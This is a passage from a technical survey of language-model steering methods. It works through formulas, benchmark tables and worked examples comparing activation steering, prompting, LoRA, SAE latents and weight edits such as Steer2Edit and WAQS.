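D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−p)

where m₀ is the strength at which the activations are closest to the surface, and L and p control how fast reliability falls. The two scores are then

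preference = (αm + β)D(m) + c

utility = γD(m) + c′

The number α measures how far each unit of strength moves the activations towards the concept. The push therefore raises preference and the decay lowers it, whereas only the decay affects utility. The table uses made-up values: m₀ = β = c = c′ = 0, α = 1, γ = 3, L = 16 and p = ½.

| Strength m | Reliability D | Preference | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
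| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 2.91 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 2.83 | 2.12 |
| 8 | 0.45 | 3.58 | 1.34 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 3.88 | 0.73 |

Going from 8 to 16 adds only 0.30 to preference but nearly halves utility.

These formulas explained more than 95% of the variation in most of the measured curves. However, m₀, L and p take separate values for positive and negative strengths, so the preference formula has nine adjustable numbers, enough to fit most smooth curves of this shape. The explanation is plausible, since steering does produce unnatural activations, but a good fit doesn't show that they cause the drop in utility.

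Xu and colleagues also had a language model score answers to AxBench questions from 0 to 2. The table compares supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with two other ways of training each intervention. RePS, from *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025), trains on preferences between answers with and without the concept. SPLIT, their own method, raises preference while keeping both kinds of answer probable.

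| Method | Gemma: matrix | Gemma: LoRA | Gemma: vector | Qwen: matrix | Qwen: LoRA | Qwen: vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1.45 | 1.52 | 1.45 | 1.13 | 1.32 | 1.58 |
| RePS | 1.64 | 1.65 | 1.56 | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.64 |
| SPLIT | 1.62 | 1.64 | 1.65 | 1.43 | 1.64 | 1.65 |
| Difference of means | – | – | 1.06 | – | – | 1.00 |

Each of the ten concepts had only eight test questions, so differences of a few hundredths mean little. The level of the intervention hardly mattered in Gemma, but in Qwen the vector did best with every training method. A vector computed as a difference of means did much worse in both models. On the personality test, where guessing gives 50%, it reached 53% in Gemma, compared with 97–99% for trained vectors. Much of the apparent advantage of weight training over steering may therefore come from the training rather than from the choice of weights. Similarly,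 trained adapters mostly beat the hand-written emoticon edit.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared more methods on far more concepts. The concepts came from automatic labels of SAE latents in two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that contained it, and the model under test wrote 72 ordinary ones.

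After training on these examples, each method had to bring the concept into answers to ten everyday instructions. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. For steering methods, Wu and colleagues used half the instructions to choose the best of 14 strengths and the other half to test it.

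They also tested whether the methods could detect the concept in a text. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The table averages the steering scores over each model's two layers and the detection scores over all four layers.

| Method | What it changes | Steering, 2B | Steering, 9B | Detection |
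|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Input | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| LoReFT | Activations, in a trained subspace | 0.71 | 0.77 | – |
| Full fine-tuning | All weights | 0.68 | – | – |
| LoRA | Weights | 0.64 | 0.59 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations, along one trained direction | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| Difference of means | Activations | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| SAE latent, chosen by label | Activations | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
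| SAE latent, chosen by detection | Activations | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.92 |
| Probe | Activations | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.94 |

Prompting worked clearly better than the other methods in the larger model. LoReFT was the best trained intervention. It edits activations, although Wu and colleagues count it as fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning was tested on only 20 concepts in the smaller model. The ranking of methods therefore doesn't match the levels at which they intervene. Among the activation methods, a direction trained to produce the concept steered more than twice as well as a difference of means, and about five times as well as a probe that was equally good at detection. Choosing an SAE latent by how well it detects the concept greatly improved detection but not steering.

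The SAE scores partly reflect the quality of the labels. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels often describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. The evaluation may also favour methods that learn to imitate GPT-4o-mini's style, because that model wrote the training examples and judged the answers.

AxBench measures damage only in the answers, so it doesn't show whether a model lost unrelated knowledge or behaved differently on unfamiliar kinds of input. Stronger steering made answers less relevant with every method. The steering task is to add a concept to an answer, so it doesn't test whether a method can remove one.

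### Closing the gap with prompting

*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) closely reproduces the prompting result, with an overall score of 1.079 for Gemma-2-9B compared with 1.075 in AxBench. The LoRA result seems to depend much more on the training set-up. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a run with four learning rates in which LoRA scored 0.914 on the 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B, well above its original 0.64 and also above the original score for prompting. These were the rates with the best steering scores, so the result may be somewhat inflated.

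SAEs also do better when researchers choose the latents more carefully. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled latents in Gemma-2-9B with the tags on Stack Exchange posts. They kept the latents that matched a tag best and had some effect on the output. In several subject areas, these steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though not as well as prompting.

This shows what SAEs can do for concepts they represent well, but not for an arbitrary concept a user might want. Tags such as "baseball" are also simpler than many of the original labels, and prompting scored higher on them too. Jørgensen and Hansen chose a separate strength for each latent and say that AxBench used one strength for all. However, Wu and colleagues report choosing the strength separately for each concept, so this probably doesn't explain the improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that the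 judge gave a concept score of zero to some answers that clearly matched the tag.

Changing how steering vectors are trained can also narrow the gap with prompting. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* reports that its training method, RePS, narrowed the gap significantly in four sizes of Gemma. When used to suppress a concept in the larger Gemma-3 models, RePS withstood prompt-based attacks that defeated defences written into the prompt.

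Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, asked what prompting does to the activations. They ran the same response with and without a steering prompt and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The prompt had a strong effect at some tokens and almost none at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector at each. They therefore let the strength depend on the activation:

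h′ = h + α ReLU(w·h + c)z

Here z is the steering direction, α is the overall strength, and w and c determine where the steering applies. With α = 1, if w·h + c is 2, −1 and 0.5 at three tokens, the method adds 2z, nothing and 0.5z. This has the same form as one neuron in a ReLU MLP, with input weights w, bias c and output weights αz. The concept-level method is therefore also a small function added to the network.

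The method trained w, c and z on responses in which prompting had worked. It outperformed existing steering methods, especially when only coherent answers counted, and compared favourably with prompting on AxBench and on personality traits. But for attributes that a single direction described poorly, training the model to produce the successful responses could work better than copying the prompt's effect on the activations.

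### Neurons, SAE latents and learned subspaces

AxBench measures control over a model's text, which an intervention can achieve without using a variable that the model itself uses. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) addresses whether an intervention uses such a variable, and covers four tasks and five models. One part compares methods for finding circuits and scores them by how faithfully circuits of different sizes reproduce the model's behaviour. The other part compares methods for finding a concept in the activations and scores them by whether changing the concept changes the model's behaviour as expected.

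Distributed alignment search was best at finding concepts. SAE latents are easier to interpret than neurons, but they matched the variables in these tasks no better. Distributed alignment search has an advantage because it trains on the task, whereas an SAE learns only to reconstruct activations. The comparison with neurons is stronger evidence against SAEs, because neurons need no training on the task either.

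A 2025 competition on the same benchmark improved on several of these results. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects each improved the circuits. Non-linear maps substantially improved results in finding concepts. Some of that gain may come from the maps' flexibility, since Sutter and colleagues matched even untrained networks with non-linear maps.

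The benchmark scores its two parts differently, so it can't show whether a circuit is better than a subspace. A successful swap also doesn't show that the model's other behaviour stayed the same.

### Turning a direction into a weight edit

A researcher can also use a concept's direction to edit the weights, as Glass and colleagues did with refusal. If v is the direction, with length 1, and W is a matrix that writes to the residual stream, their edit can be written as

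W′ = (I − vvᵀ)W

where I is the identity matrix. It has the same effect as projecting v out of the matrix's output on every later input. For example, let v be (0.6, 0.8) and let W have the rows (2, 0) and (0, 1). For h = (1, 1), the output is (2, 1), and its projection on v is 2. The edited matrix has the rows (1.28, −0.48) and (−0.96, 0.36). Its output is (0.8, −0.6), which has a projection of 0.

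The match is exact for one matrix, but other matrices write to the residual stream too. If an attention block contributes 2 along v and an MLP contributes 3, editing only the MLP leaves the attention block's 2. Removing the concept completely requires editing every matrix that writes to the stream, including the one that turns tokens into vectors. Projecting out v at one layer while the model runs has a different effect, because earlier layers can still use the concept.

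Clamping v to a value c converts to a weight edit in a similar way, by combining W′ with a bias of cv (if the layer had no bias before). The edited model needs no special code to run. But if the direction captures only part of a concept, so does the edit, and later fine-tuning may weaken its effect.

A change to one neuron or coordinate is just as easy to convert. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, write a layer's output as

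Wx = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …

where w₁ is the first column of W. Multiplying x₁ by 1.5 on every input is the same as multiplying that column by 1.5.

They used this to test whether steering a whole attention head is too coarse. Without steering, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 70.5% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. Steering all 128 coordinates of one head with an existing method raised this to 73.7%, but steering one well-chosen coordinate raised it to 74.5%. Steering four helpful coordinates together did better still, and adding two harmful ones lowered the result. They had tested 32 of the head's 128 coordinates, so some of the best one's lead may be luck. Still, a single coordinate of the network with no obvious meaning can evidently work as well as a vector designed for the task.

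### Spreading an edit over components

Instead of removing a direction everywhere, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, use it to decide which attention heads and neurons to change, and by how much. They first compute the direction v as a difference of means. For a component with the matrix W, the edit is

ΔW = λukᵀ

They choose u, k and λ in turn. The vector u must point along v, so that the edit changes the component's output only in the concept's direction. The vector k determines which inputs trigger the edit. They set it to Wᵀv, scaled to length 1, so that the edit is strongest on inputs where the component's output along v is already largest.

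The strength λ depends on the component's average contribution. If μ is the average input to the component, g is the cosine similarity between v and Wμ. It is positive if the component normally promotes the concept and negative if it opposes it. Then

λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − ρa, 0) / (ρ(1 − a))

where ρ controls the total amount of editing and a controls how many components are left alone. With ρ = 0.5 and a = 0.4, components with |g| below 0.2 don't change. A component with g = 0.5 gets λ = 1, and one with g = −0.35 gets λ = −0.5.

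A little algebra shows what this does. With v scaled to length 1, the component's output along v after the edit is

vᵀ(W + ΔW)h = (1 + λ/‖Wᵀv‖)vᵀWh

The edit therefore multiplies what the component already writes along v by a constant. If λ is −‖Wᵀv‖, the constant is 0 and the edit projects out v. A negative value closer to 0 weakens the component's contribution, and a positive value amplifies it. A steering vector, by contrast, adds the concept even where no component was writing it.

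Sun and colleagues found that, at equal performance on other tasks, the method outperformed the strongest steering method by 17.2% on safety, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening the reasoning. These results don't show whether it would beat fine-tuning on the same examples.

### Folding input-dependent steering into the weights

A fixed vector moves every activation equally, including those that already express the concept strongly. Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, let the push depend on the activation without slowing the model down. They train a quadratic probe, which scores an activation x for the concept as

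f(x) = xᵀPx + w·x + c

where P is a symmetric matrix. They then move x in the direction that raises the score fastest:

x′ = x + α(2Px + w) = (I + 2αP)x + αw

The new activation is a matrix times x plus a constant. If x came from a layer that computes Wh + b, one can therefore make the same change by setting that layer's weights to (I + 2αP)W and its bias to (I + 2αP)b + αw. Zhu and Khalili prove that, among smooth probes, only those of degree two or less allow this exact conversion.

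An example with one number shows the benefit. Suppose activations with the concept have mean 3 and variance 1, and those without it have mean 0 and variance 4. If both groups are normally distributed, the best probe gives a push of

(3 − x)/1 − (0 − x)/4 = 3 − 0.75x

With α = 0.5, the intervention is x′ = 0.625x + 1.5. It moves 0 to 1.5 and 2 to 2.75, and leaves 4 unchanged. A fixed vector that also moved 0 to 1.5 would move 4 to 5.5. If both groups had a variance of 1, the shift would be 3 for every x, which is ordinary difference-of-means steering.

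Zhu and Khalili report that their method matched or improved on constant steering for truthfulness, refusal and sycophancy while preserving general performance. For models with thousands of activations per layer, they build P from a few directions to keep it small. The conversion still limits how selective the steering can be. Heyman and Vandeputte's formula can switch steering off completely at some tokens, but it does this with a ReLU, which can't be absorbed exactly into an existing matrix.

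### Combining levels during analysis and training

Researchers can use a circuit to decide which concepts to change. In 2024, Marks and colleagues removed unwanted SAE latents from a classifier's circuit. The circuit identifies the latents that affect the classification, and a person then judges from each latent's meaning whether the classifier should use it. This works only if the latents separate the unwanted concept from the useful ones. If a single latent stood for both "doctor" and "male", a person could not remove "male" without also removing "doctor".

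Chen and colleagues also combined steering with fine-tuning in their work on persona vectors. They add the vector for an unwanted trait while the model trains, so that the weights don't have to supply the trait, and stop adding it afterwards.

Suppose a model's level of flattery is 0, and the training examples would raise it to 2. If the vector adds 2 during training, the examples don't push the weights toward more flattery, and the level returns to 0 when the vector is removed. If the vector adds only 1.5, training can change the weights to supply the other 0.5, which remains after the vector is removed. The weights can also learn any kind of flattery in the examples that the vector doesn't produce.
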